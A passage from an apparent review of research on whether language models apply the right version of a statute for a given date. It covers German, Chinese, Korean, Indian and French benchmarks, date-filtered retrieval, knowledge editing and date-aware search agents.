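Their explanation is that search engines favour fresh pages and so return the current text of a statute even when the question is about the past. Another of their sample questions shows how this could happen. On 3 March 2017 a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking a judge, although one is available. This was unlawful at the time, because section 81a of the code of criminal procedure required a judge's order unless delay would endanger the investigation. Since 24 August 2017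 the police have been able to order such samples themselves. A search for the rule will now mostly find pages that describe the new one. These pages are accurate, on topic and in some cases official, but the rule they describe did not yet apply when the officer ordered the sample.

This explanation fits the scores, but an earlier date also makes the question harder in other ways. A section that applied in 2006 may have changed several times since, so the model has more versions to choose from, and fewer pages quote the one it needs. The lack of a clear effect in the other settings is a reason to attribute the effect to the search rather than to a general preference for newer law in the models. Prior and colleagues call their evidence for such a preference mixed, and *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) looks for it more directly in Chinese court cases.

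Models that can decide whether to search can still get recent amendments wrong. Web access raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share of correct outcomes after the cutoff from 24% to 63%, but GPT-5.1's only from 40% to 47%. GPT-5.1 still had the version fully right in just 17% of its answers. One possible reason is that a model that confidently recalls the rule about signed letters doesn't search for a newer one.

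### When the date filter selects the wrong version

Every question in the benchmark states when the facts happened, and a pattern-matching rule can find the date. Real enquiries often omit the date or contain several. Even the tenant's case has two, the date of the notice and the date of the objection, and the second determines which rule applies. Both fall after the amendment, so a filter would retrieve the right rule with either date. If the landlord had given notice in December 2024 and the tenant had objected in January 2025, a filter that picked the first date would have retrieved the old rule.

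Transitional provisions are harder for a date filter to handle. The act that raised the auditor's cap changed the wording of section 323 from 1 July 2021, but the new cap applies only to audits of financial years that begin after 31 December 2021 (Bundestag, 2021). If an auditor signs off a company's accounts for the calendar year 2021 in March 2022, a filter set to March 2022 admits the section with the €1.5 million cap, although the €1 million cap still governs that audit. The filter would then cause a newer-version error, which it is meant to prevent, and a company with a loss of €1.2 million would be told that it could recover the full amount.

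The act that let tenants object by email creates a similar problem for commercial leases. The old rule treated a lease of more than a year as indefinite if it was not in writing. The new rule requires only text form, but for leases that began before 2025 the old rule applied until 1 January 2026, unless the parties agreed to change the lease in the meantime. For a shop owner who agreed a ten-year lease by email in 2024 and asked about it in June 2025, a filter set to June 2025 would have supplied the new rule and made the ten-year term look secure.

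Both acts put the transitional provision in a separate introductory statute rather than in the code it concerns, so a system that picks one code and searches only there will never retrieve the provision. Prior and colleagues' sample questions do not raise this problem, because the audit in March 2020 came before any of the changes and the rule for older leases does not cover a residential tenant's objection.

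### Writing the new law into the model

Retrieval changes the model's input without changing the model. The alternative is to change the model itself, either by training it further on the new text or by *knowledge editing*, which adjusts its weights to replace particular facts.

An early test found that models can learn to recite a new provision without getting much better at applying it. In *LeKUBE*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) had law students invent 180 changes to articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code, then tried to teach the new versions to four small Chinese models, including Baichuan2-13B-Chat and ChatGLM3-6B. After further training of all their weights, three of the four could recite between 77% and 94% of the new articles word for word. On multiple-choice questions that applied the articles to a scenario, the same three models went from 42%, 42% and 37% correct to 44%,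 40% and 40%. Placing the right article in the prompt, without any training, gave 64%, 49% and 44%. After training, the models were also little or no better at identifying which article a new text came from.

After editing with ROME, a knowledge-editing method that rewrites a small part of the network, three of the four models could not answer a single scenario question correctly. ROME was designed for short facts, such as the name of a city, whereas an article of the Criminal Law averages about 136 Chinese characters.

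Amendments also keep coming, and each round of training can disturb what the model learned before. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a small Qwen3 model twenty invented facts one after another. When they trained it on repeated statements of each fact, by the end it answered only 1% of questions about the earlier nineteen correctly. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, including questions, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge, the figure was 46%. The original model reached 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt, although under more lenient marking. This suggests that adding amendments one by one, as gazettes publish them, would be a poor way to keep a model current, though the experiment used invented facts rather than statutes, and a large developer that retrains a model on an entire collection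 has more options.

Even perfect editing would leave the model without the old rule, such as the €1 million cap, which courts still need for facts that predate the amendment. In *LexTempus*, Santosh and Vuong (2025) try to avoid this loss with a system that freezes the original model and trains a small add-on module on court judgments in date order. When the text becomes unusually hard to predict, a sign that legal language has shifted, the system freezes that module too and starts another. On judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice, it predicted the next words better than ordinary retraining did. However, the base model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the tests measured prediction and the quality of generated paragraphs, not whether the model applied the right law. The system also combines its modules by how closely their training texts resemble the text being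 processed, not by date, so, like embedding search, it has difficulty distinguishing two versions that differ by a single figure.

Each new generation of models has a later training cutoff, but recent models still have trouble matching versions of a statute to dates from memory. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date and asked which version was in force. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 61%, when it could reason before answering, and GPT-5.4 reached 60%. Both did much better when the question named a version and asked only whether it was in force on that date, scoring 93% and 91% respectively. Without reasoning, they scored 64% and 67% on that yes-or-no task, not far above chance.

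## Chinese court cases on either side of the 2021 Civil Code

China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced nine statutes, including those on contracts, property, marriage and inheritance. Chinese courts still apply the old statutes to many disputes about earlier events. For example, a court hearing a case in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 may have to apply law that is no longer in force. For *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Yiqian Huang and colleagues collected judgments from either side of the change and tested whether models would choose the old law or the Code. The models usually chose the Code, even where the court had applied the old law. Choosing the Code in those cases is a newer-version error, the opposite of the mistake models tended to make when answering from memory about recent German amendments.

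### How Chinese courts choose between the old law and the Code

The Supreme People's Court issued transitional rules in December 2020. As Conventus Law (2021) summarises them, courts normally apply the law in force when the relevant facts occurred, but they apply the Code if those facts continued after it took effect. If the parties to an older contract were still performing it in 2021, the old law governs disputes that arose before the Code took effect, and the Code governs later ones.

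There are several exceptions. The Code applies where the old law had no rule, unless that would clearly harm a party's rights, add to its obligations or upset its reasonable expectations. Some of the Code's provisions also apply to earlier events, such as those on when an heir loses the right to inherit. According to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's 2020 Accomplishments in Transitioning to the Civil Code* (2021), the Code can also apply to older disputes if it better protects a party's rights, upholds public order and promotes "socialist core values". A model therefore has to work out which event matters and whether an exception covers it, not just find a date in the case file.

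### The test and its results

The benchmark, TALD-Bench, contains 51,956 civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. Software extracted the facts, the plaintiff's claims and the provisions that the court cited. The model receives only the facts and claims and has to name the provisions that apply, and its answers are compared with the court's citations. Huang and colleagues chose to include equal numbers of judgments based on the old statutes and on the Code, so the split does not show how often courts apply the old law.

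An answer's score is the number of provisions that the model and the court both chose in the same version, divided by the number that either of them chose. Suppose a court decides a dispute over a mortgaged flat under one provision of the old Contract Law and one of the old Property Law. The model gives the same Contract Law provision, but it gives the Code's replacement for the Property Law provision and adds a provision on negligence that the court did not use. The Property Law provision and its replacement count as one, so the model and the court chose three provisions in total and fully agreed on one, for a score of 1/3. Without the negligence provision, the score would be 1/2. If the model had given both of the court's provisions in their Code versions, it would have scored 0.

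The test covered nine models, with reasoning switched on or set to a high level. Each model answered four random samples of 100 cases from each half. The table also shows their results on old-law cases after a short reminder about timing.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 | 0.474 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 |
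| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 | 0.386 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.350 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 | 0.330 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.416 |

Every model scored above 0.70 when the Code governed and below 0.25 when the old law did. Choosing the wrong provisions lowers the score in both sets of cases, so it can't easily explain a gap this wide. Huang and colleagues also sorted the errors by type, giving each one less weight if the case required several laws. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the weighted errors consisted of applying the Code where the old law governed. The reverse error accounted for at most 14%.

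One marking rule inflates the first of these figures. In an old-law case, an answer that cites both the old provision and its replacement counts as a newer-version error. A lawyer might well write that the old Contract Law governs and then mention the corresponding article of the Code for reference. A model that did the same would get no credit for that provision.

### Newer models and the cost of leaning less towards the Code

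A supplementary test covered the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, but not GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. Every model tested still did worse on old-law cases at every reasoning setting, though the best had improved. On those cases, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.410 at medium effort, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.279 and 0.323.

GPT-5.6 Sol made some of this improvement by doing worse on new-law cases. At medium effort, it scored only 0.682 on those, lower than any of the original nine models. It was still better overall, but by much less than its old-law score suggests. Its average across the two halves was about 0.55, compared with 0.49 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest average of the nine.

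Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what share of a user's cases fall under the old law. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.029 on old-law cases and 0.803 on new-law ones. At its second-highest reasoning setting, it scored 0.360 and 0.614. If half the cases fell under the old law, reasoning would raise the average score from 0.42 to 0.49. If only one in ten did, reasoning would lower it from 0.73 to 0.59. The two settings have the same average score when about 36% of cases fall under the old law.

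### Knowing a timing rule and using it

Huang and colleagues gave the nine models two short quizzes to test whether they lacked knowledge of the old statutes or the transitional rules.

One quiz had 50 questions, each with the text of a provision and two statutes it might have come from. The legal experts who prepared it picked provisions whose substance had changed. Under the old Succession Law, for example, if a child died before the parent whose estate was being divided, that child's descendants inherited the child's share. The Code extends this to the children of a brother or sister who died before the deceased. The models got 88% to 100% of these questions right.

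The other quiz had 16 questions on the transitional rules. In one, a contract was signed before the Code took effect and the dispute was about its performance afterwards, so the correct answer was that the Code governs. Every model got more than 80% of the questions right, but the same models then applied the Code to many cases that the old law governed.

These quizzes were much easier than the cases, though. Both offered only two options, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The questions on timing also stated the decisive facts in a sentence, whereas in a case the model has to pick them out. GPT-5.4 did much worse on the open-ended LexKairos questions about which version was in force. Even there, according to Li and colleagues, an average of 85% of the models' wrong answers named the right statute but omitted the version label or got it wrong. The models may therefore be able to recall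 what the old and new rules contain without reliably identifying when each was in force.

Difficulty with dates probably doesn't explain the errors. In other parts of LexKairos, GPT-5.4 put four events from a case in the right order 98% of the time and counted the days between two events correctly just as often, without reasoning first. It did much worse when it had to apply a legal rule to the timeline. It correctly decided whether a right had expired under a fixed legal deadline only 59% of the time, or 69% with reasoning.

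### More reasoning and a reminder

Giving a model more time to reason helped only some of the nine models. GPT-5.4 rose from 0.021 on old-law cases without reasoning to 0.237 at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 0.131 and 0.146 at every setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 between 0.014 and 0.026. Qwen3-30B, one of the smallest models, scored 0.292 in its version without reasoning, the highest old-law score of any original model without a reminder, but only 0.020 in its reasoning version.

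A short reminder to pay attention to when events happened, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity helped far more, although it stated no rule and gave no hint of the answer. With it, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.416 at high effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.474. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 0.113 at its maximum setting, and only 0.156 when Huang and colleagues added a summary of the transitional rules. The summary raised some of the other models' scores further, such as Qwen3-80B's from 0.386 to 0.512, but most of the improvement came from the reminder alone.

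The reminder mainly helped models that reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4's score rose only from 0.021 to 0.087 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.013 to 0.028. At low effort, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.082 to 0.444, slightly higher than its score at high effort with the same reminder. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge and reasoning ability but settle on the familiar newer law before using them. As support, they compare old-law scores with results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Across ten combinations of model and setting, the rank correlation was 0.19 without the reminder and 0.70 with it, so the models that reason best on other tasks benefited most. But ten is a small sample, and most of the combinations are pairs of settings for the same model.

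The experiment also has a serious gap, because Huang and colleagues tried the reminder only on old-law cases. A model told to watch for retroactivity might name the old statutes more often in every case, including those the Code governs. Its score on old-law cases would then rise even if it had become no better at telling the two kinds of case apart. The trade-off in GPT-5.6 Luna's results shows that this could happen. Anyone adding such a reminder to a legal assistant should first test it on both kinds of case.

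### Whether the reminder makes models reconsider

Huang and colleagues also looked for signs that the reminder made the models less certain about a question they had treated as settled. They ran four open-weight models on their own computers, which gave them access to the probability of every possible next token. They then measured the *entropy* of these probabilities wherever a model's written reasoning named a law or discussed when it applied.

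Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is the negative of the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm. If the model is certain of the next token, the entropy is 0. If it gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the entropy is about 0.33, and if the two are equally likely, it is about 0.69.

Entropy and accuracy were both higher with a reminder in all four models. With the longer reminder, Qwen3-30B's average entropy rose from 0.315 to 0.462 and its old-law score from 0.020 to 0.450. This is consistent with the model weighing the old law against the new, but doesn't prove it. Entropy is calculated over the model's whole vocabulary, so it reflects uncertainty about phrasing as well as about which law applies. The reminder may also change what the model writes about at these points. Higher entropy didn't always come with better answers. Qwen3-235B's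 entropy was slightly higher with the long reminder than with the short one, but its score stayed at about 0.52.

With the same short reminder, Qwen3-235B scored 0.524 on the researchers' computers but 0.330 through a commercial service. The samples of cases differed, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The direction of the reminder's effect is therefore more certain than its size.

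### How much the Chinese result shows

The random samples cover only a small part of the benchmark, but the gap between the two halves is many times larger than the sampling error. Other features of the test matter more than the small sample size.

The researchers define the score by provision, but when sorting errors they group citations into "statutory families", such as the old Contract Law together with the Code's contract provisions. If the score also uses these families, a model can cite the wrong article from the right family without losing points. The new-law scores of 0.70 to 0.84 suggest that the score does use them, because they would be surprisingly high for exact articles, given how poorly models recalled Chinese article numbers in the test by Xu and colleagues. TALD-Bench may therefore measure whether a model picks the right statute but reveal little about whether it finds the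 right rule within it.

The change was also unusual because the Code replaced the Contract Law entirely. A model that wrongly applies the Code cites a different statute, so a reader who knows the date of the contract can spot the error. An ordinary amendment keeps the statute's name and often the section number, which makes a similar error harder to spot. The models may also be less likely to cite a statute that no longer exists, a tendency that would not affect them in the same way when a legislature changes one figure in a section.

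Judges' citations are a reasonable but imperfect answer key, partly because judges make mistakes. A list of citations also does not show what role each provision played. If the old law contains only a general principle, the transitional rules let a court use the Code's more specific provisions in its reasoning while still deciding under the old law. The facts are also easier to work from than a client's own account would be, because they come from the judgments, where a judge had already sorted out what mattered.

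Using the wrong version of the law doesn't always lead to a wrong result, because the Civil Code kept much of the old law's content. In the Thai test by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, models lost no points on 331 questions where an amendment had changed only the wording. TALD-Bench does not separate provisions that changed in substance from those that only moved, so its scores do not show how many answers would have misled a client.

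### The same tendency in Korean law

A Korean test found a similar preference for newer law, although its models were told about the change. For *CALRK-Bench*, Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) wrote 100 questions that each summarise a judgment and describe a change in the law. The model must choose from four options when the act and the trial would have to take place for a court to reach the same conclusion. Guessing would get 25% right.

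With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly when the later rule applied but only 5% when the earlier one did. Llama 3.3 70B got 62% and 0%. The scores for the earlier rule are so far below chance that the models must have consistently favored a wrong option.

More reasoning helped much more here than it had with most models on the Chinese cases. GPT-5 got 43% of the earlier-rule questions right at low effort and 50% at medium effort, with no further gain at high effort. Gemini 3 Flash went from 20% at minimal effort to 72% at low effort, not far below its 82% on later-rule questions. One likely reason is that each question describes the change and asks about timing, which serves as a reminder.

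Only eight of the 100 questions concern amendments to statutes. The others involve reversals of precedent or rulings that a law is unconstitutional, both of which can affect past events differently from an amendment. The Korean result is therefore good evidence that models have trouble with earlier rules in general, but weak evidence about how they handle amended statutes.

### Models that keep to the old rule

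*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026), an Indian study, points in the opposite direction. It tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity's Sonar and the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp on 60 contract-law cases. Ten of the cases concerned the Specific Relief Act, which governs when a court can order someone to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Judges had wide discretion over such orders until a 2018 amendment made them the normal remedy, with exceptions.

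ChatGPT got seven of these ten cases right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. On the other 50 cases they got 92%, 80% and 72% right. John and colleagues attribute the drop to "precedent overfitting", meaning that the large number of older judgments in the training data outweighs the more recent amendment. They acknowledge that their test cannot show that this is the cause.

Even the pattern is uncertain, because with ten cases one answer changes the result by ten percentage points. One of the ten is labelled as a control case, and the descriptions of two others mention no 2018 change. Not all the mistakes involved old law. Perplexity invented a seven-day period for remedying a breach, when the amended Act requires at least 30 days' written notice. In another case, Meta AI answered as if it were settled whether the amendment applies to earlier contracts, and rated its confidence at 10 out of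 10. The Supreme Court had ruled on that question in 2022 but recalled the ruling in 2024. John and colleagues had also removed specific dates from the cases, and a model would normally need those dates to choose a version of the Act.

Models preferred China's new Code to the old statutes, even though courts and scholars had been writing about those statutes for decades, so the volume of older text can't be the whole explanation for the Indian result. Models may have learned the Indian change less thoroughly because it amended parts of an existing Act, whereas the Code was a major reform with a new name and wide publicity. That would explain why the two results differ, but no one has tested it with the same models and the same kind of question.

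*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models changed their predictions correctly when given a revised law. It covered 31 types of revision, such as widening an offence, adding a condition or changing a penalty. The models did well when the revision should have made no difference and badly when it should have changed the outcome. The language models adapted better only when the penalty changed. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark of Taiwanese law, describes this failure to adapt as falling back on outdated concepts from training. Han and colleagues suspect that the models match keywords without understanding the revision, since they did worse when the case described the relevant fact indirectly. A model that overlooks a revision will seem biased towards the old law even if it isn't.

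### When to apply the old law and when the new

A model that has the dates and the transitional rules should not favour either version of the law. Under the Chinese rules, a loan made and repaid late in 2019 falls under the old Contract Law, even if the lender sues in 2023. If the borrower was still repaying the loan in 2022 and missed an instalment that year, the Code governs the dispute. A date filter would therefore have to use the date of the disputed event, because the contract date is the same in both cases.

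A preference for current law makes more sense when a question contains no date. Someone who asks how much notice to give a tenant next month needs the rule in force today, and many other everyday questions also call for current law. Most legal benchmarks also give developers little reason to discourage this preference. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 benchmarks and found that 44 cite statutes in their reference answers but only nine record which version.

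The preference does most harm in litigation and legal research, which usually concern past events. Just over half of the 156,650 Thai decisions that Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked cite law that has since been amended or repealed. A model that explained those decisions using today's statutes would often cite text that the judges never applied. If someone describes a dispute without saying when it happened, a model can abstain, or it can give the answer under each version and explain which event determines the version that applies.

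## French tax questions answered from dated versions of the code

In 2018 France's standard rate of corporate income tax was 33⅓%, and since 2022 it has been 25%. Article 219 of the general tax code sets the rate, so anyone who checks a 2018 tax return needs an old version of that article. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, built the benchmark FiscalQA Pro from changes like this. Eleven models answered an average of 2.7% of its questions correctly when given the right article in its current wording, and 99.1% when given the wording that applied on the date in the question. The gap is wide partly because the researchers kept only questions that the current text can't answer.

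Using the wrong version of the code can lead to a large error in the tax owed. *IS* (2018), a notice from the French tax administration (Direction générale des finances publiques), lists the 2018 corporate tax rates as 28% on the first €500,000 of profit and 33⅓% on the rest. A company with €1 million in profit that was too large for the reduced small-business rate therefore owed about €306,667. Applying today's 25% rate would give €250,000, almost €57,000 too little.

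### Why an ordinary search finds the wrong version

The code had an article 219 in 2018 and has one now, so a search for the number matches both versions. Similarity search doesn't help much either, because successive versions often differ by a single figure and so have nearly identical embeddings, like the two versions of section 4 in the warehouse example.

*TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap in a set of invented Korean rules with several versions each. The average similarity between candidate documents was 0.61 for laws and 0.73 for terms of service, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 in five other benchmarks of questions about time. A language model wrote these rules and varied them quite freely, so real versions that differ by one figure are probably even more similar.

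Many legal search tools hold only the current text, and Cymbler and colleagues believe that most do. Such a tool can't answer a question about 2018, however good its search is, although it also can't confuse two versions of article 219. The main French tax code has had 21,040 versions of 3,696 articles, an average of 5.7 per article. Article 81, on tax-exempt income, has had 94. An index with one version of each article would contain less than a fifth of those versions. Adding the code's annexes and the separate book of tax procedures brings the total to 32,436 versions, dated from 1938 to 2031. The future dates belong to provisions that Parliament has enacted but postponed.

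### Questions with one exact answer

Cymbler and colleagues used software to scan the version histories for rates and thresholds that had changed between versions. They then wrote each question by hand, with a date and an exact answer, and a French tax professional reviewed the set. They published 221 questions but scored only 209. Of the other 12, eight contained errors or did not make clear sense for their date, and four asked for an amount that the tax administration updates each year outside the code.

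The 209 questions cover 33 articles and dates from 1989 to 2025. Nearly half concern local business and housing taxes, and 34 come from one article. Most are about obscure amounts, such as an allowance that rises with inflation or the tax on one type of network installation.

A program marks an answer correct only if it contains both the number of the right article and the right figure, within a small tolerance. Cymbler and colleagues avoided an LLM judge because one that had learned the 25% rate might accept it for 2018. Anyone can check the marks against the tax code. The program seems to accept the right figure anywhere in the answer, so a model that listed both 25% and 33⅓% without choosing could pass. The article number hardly affects the marks, since 175 of the 209 questions already contain it.

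### Four ways of supplying the law

The models answered the questions under four conditions. In the first, they worked closed-book. In the second, they received the current version of the right article, which is more help than they would get from an ordinary tool that has to find the article first. In the third, they received the version of the right article that applied on the date in the question. In the fourth, a search system had to find both the article and the version.

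The search system ranks articles in two ways, with embeddings and with BM25, a keyword method that gives more weight to rare words. It merges the two lists by *reciprocal rank fusion*, which gives an article 1/(*K* + *r*) points for position *r* on each list, where *K* is a constant, and adds up the points. The system keeps the top five articles and then picks the version of each one that was in force on the date in the question, so the similarity search never has to distinguish between versions of the same article.

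The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Closed-book | Current text | Dated text, found by search | Dated text, right article supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7 | 10.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0 | 8.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
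| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4 | 0.5 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Mistral Large | 0.5 | 1.4 | 98.1 | 99.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 | 0.5 | 97.1 | 98.1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 97.1 | 94.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 95.2 | 99.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.7 | 98.3 | 99.1 |

With the dated text, even Gemma 3 27B, one of the smallest models, got more than 95% of the questions right. The five articles returned by the search included the right version for all but two questions, both on article 1417. With the current text, Claude Opus 4.7 got 10.5% right, although the old figures were almost never in that text. The model may have memorized some of them, or worked backwards from an amount that rises with inflation.

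### What these scores do not show

The closed-book score of 3.0% is low because of how Cymbler and colleagues chose the questions. They put each candidate question to the models four times and dropped it if any model gave the right figure even once. The score therefore doesn't measure how often models know old tax law. It is above zero mainly because models don't give the same answer every time. In the final test, at least one model gave the right figure for 37 of the 209 questions.

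The models were also bound to fail with the current text, because a second filter removed questions whose answer still appeared in today's version of the article. The answer was missing from that version for 208 of the 209 remaining questions. Cymbler and colleagues acknowledge this. A commercial tool that holds only current law would do far better with ordinary users, because many of them ask about current law.

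The 98.3% is more informative, because the search could have failed. But the questions made the search easy, since they all give a date and most give the article number. The answer is also a figure that the model can copy from the text. Long articles had to be shortened to fit the prompt, and a check confirmed that they still contained the right figure in every case. In the German questions on older law, by contrast, Prior and colleagues put the date among the facts of a case and never asked for the old law outright. The model also had to apply the rule, not just find it. Scores were much lower, even with a date filter.

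An earlier abstract of *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* reported lower accuracy with dated text, based on 35 questions and four models. The models got 83% right when the system had to find the article and 87% when they were given it. One likely reason for the later improvement is that the first version of the test cut articles off after 6,000 characters, which removed the answer from some of the longest ones. The final version allows 8,000 characters and selects the passages closest to the question.

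The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. Cymbler and Guez work for Talia, a tax-AI company in Paris, and Fabre works for Databricks, a data and AI company. They published the collection, the questions and the models' answers, so others can check the marking, but nobody else can try the search system on new questions because they kept it private. They trained its embedding model partly on current versions of four articles that account for 28 of the test questions, though they report that none of the answers appeared in that training text.

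The paper is also inconsistent about its main example. In the introduction, Cymbler and colleagues claim that a leading model asked for the 2018 company tax rate will reliably answer 25%. They later explain that they avoided headline rates, including the one in article 219, because leading models reliably memorise them. If models got the 2018 rate wrong every time, the question would have passed both filters and there would have been no reason to avoid it. The paper describes a model that answered 25%, both closed-book and with the current text, but article 219 is not in the scored set, so the benchmark gives no error rate for it.

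FiscalQA Pro does not test other version problems, such as presenting a rule that has been enacted but is not yet in force as if it already applied. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) includes a very small test of this, run on 12 September 2026, eighteen days before some amendments took effect. With the two collections that contained the amendments, the system made this mistake in one of five answers. It answered correctly when asked directly whether a provision was in force, so the information was available but the system did not always use it.

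Models also make errors on questions that compare versions of the code. In *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), nine closed-book models ordered a series of amendments by amount instead of date, as if official amounts only ever rise. France's company tax rate fell, so a model that did this would list the rates in reverse order. Retrieval did not fully solve the problem, because a model still confused the order of a longer series whose dates were in separate documents.

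A French court may also cite an article "in its version prior to" a particular law. To find that version, a system needs a record of which act produced each wording. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) lists this among several things that a plain similarity search lacks.

### Training a model to search by date

Cymbler and colleagues' system handles dates outside the model, whereas Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, trained a model to include dates in its own searches. Their system, LegalSearch-R1, uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It can search the web, read web pages and query a collection of 16 major Chinese statutes in all their past versions. For each query to the collection, a second model extracts any dates, and the tool removes versions that were not in force at the time.

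Fan and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning on 3,584 questions, of which 2,104 mention a year. The model answers each question eight times and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Training then makes the better answers more likely. The size of the adjustment depends on each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average for the eight answers, divided by their standard deviation. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A correct answer therefore has a larger advantage on a hard question than on an easy one.

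The training also gives extra weight to tokens the model was uncertain about. Fan and colleagues reason that the model is often uncertain when it plans a search and has to decide whether to include a date. The reward depended only on the answer and its format, but the number of dated searches still rose from about 100 to more than 250 during training.

LegalSearch-R1 did best at reciting an article as it stood on a given date, such as article 46 of the Criminal Procedure Law in March 2004. It scored 96.7 out of 100 for matching the official wording. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 63.3 closed-book, and DeepPlanner, the best of the other search agents, scored 54.0 with web search. LegalSearch-R1's high score is mostly due to the statute collection, which contains the text the model has to recite.

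LegalSearch-R1 averaged 55.9 across all seven tasks in the main test, which include predicting criminal charges and answering clients' questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 50.6. Without the recitation task, the averages are almost the same, at 49.1 and 48.4. That is still a good result for a much smaller model, and the untrained Qwen model averaged only 33.5 on those six tasks without search. But the small gap suggests that finding the right version gave LegalSearch-R1 little advantage in legal analysis over a larger model without search. The comparison includes none of the leading models of 2026.

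Fan and colleagues also report that their agent, LegalSearch-R1, beats other agents by 57.7% to 80.3% on "temporal consistency". Their main evidence is a count of searches that mention a date. LegalSearch-R1 made 502 of these in the main test, while the other agents made 97 to 227. But a dated search can still return the wrong law, and an agent that searches more often will tend to make more dated searches.

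Fan and colleagues give the example of a couple who both died in 2004 and left three conflicting wills: a handwritten one from 2001, a notarised one from 2002 and an audio recording from 2004. The old Inheritance Law gives priority to the notarised will, whereas the 2021 Civil Code gives it to the latest one. The agent learned from the web that the rule had changed, searched the statutes with the year 2004, and correctly chose the notarised will. Fan and colleagues credit the date filter with excluding the Code, but the printed record of the search shows articles of the Code alongside the old law, so the model seems to have chosen the right version itself.

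### Ranking by date instead of filtering

A filter that relies on the wrong date deletes the right version, and the model then has no chance to find it. TimelyRAG, the system that Nam and colleagues built, only moves versions up or down the list. It first runs an ordinary search, then gives each result a new score:

score = (1 − α) × *S* + α × *T*

*S* is the similarity between the question and the document, and *T* measures how well their dates fit. If the date in the question falls within the period when a rule was valid, the gap between them is zero. Otherwise it is the time to the nearest end of that period, and *T* falls as the gap grows. The weight α is higher when the question gives a precise date. (The full formula also considers when the question and the document entered the system.)

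In the warehouse example, the 50 kg version of section 4 ended on 30 June 2026, 46 days before the inspection on 15 August. A filter set to the inspection date would exclude that version, although the business licensed in May can still rely on its limit. TimelyRAG would rank the 50 kg version below the 30 kg version but could still return it.

Nam and colleagues tested this on 12,000 questions about invented Korean laws, university regulations, company policies and terms of service. Their measure, nDCG@5, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a search places the right documents near the top of its first five results. Keyword search alone scored 0.209. Adding a date filter lowered the score to 0.168, while TimelyRAG raised it to 0.282. A filter that took its dates from the answer key did best, at 0.332. Filtering by date can therefore help, and the ordinary filter probably did badly because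 its dates were wrong or incomplete.

All of these scores are low. Even with TimelyRAG and the best embedding model, the first ten results contained a document needed for the answer for only a third of the questions on law. The French search did far better, but most of its questions gave the article number. TimelyRAG also lowered the keyword search score from 0.186 to 0.157 on one type of company-policy question, about past versions of a rule. Llama 3.3 70B wrote both the rules and the questions, and two members of the research group checked only 50 of them, so the exact figures may not hold for real statutes.

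Some developers prefer to use explicit rules to choose the applicable version of a document before a model writes an answer. DeepKnown, a Chinese system already in use, does this for questions that come up at public-service counters, such as whether a firm qualifies for a subsidy. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes how DeepKnown also checks a document's scope, since a rule can be in force but apply only in another city.

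### Which date to use

Like the German date filter, the French search can select the text for a given date but can't determine which date matters. In tax law, the obvious date is often wrong. Under the finance bill for 2019, published by the Assemblée nationale, provisions apply to income tax for 2018 unless they state otherwise, so the tax on a salary earned in March 2018 may depend on a law that Parliament passed in December 2018.

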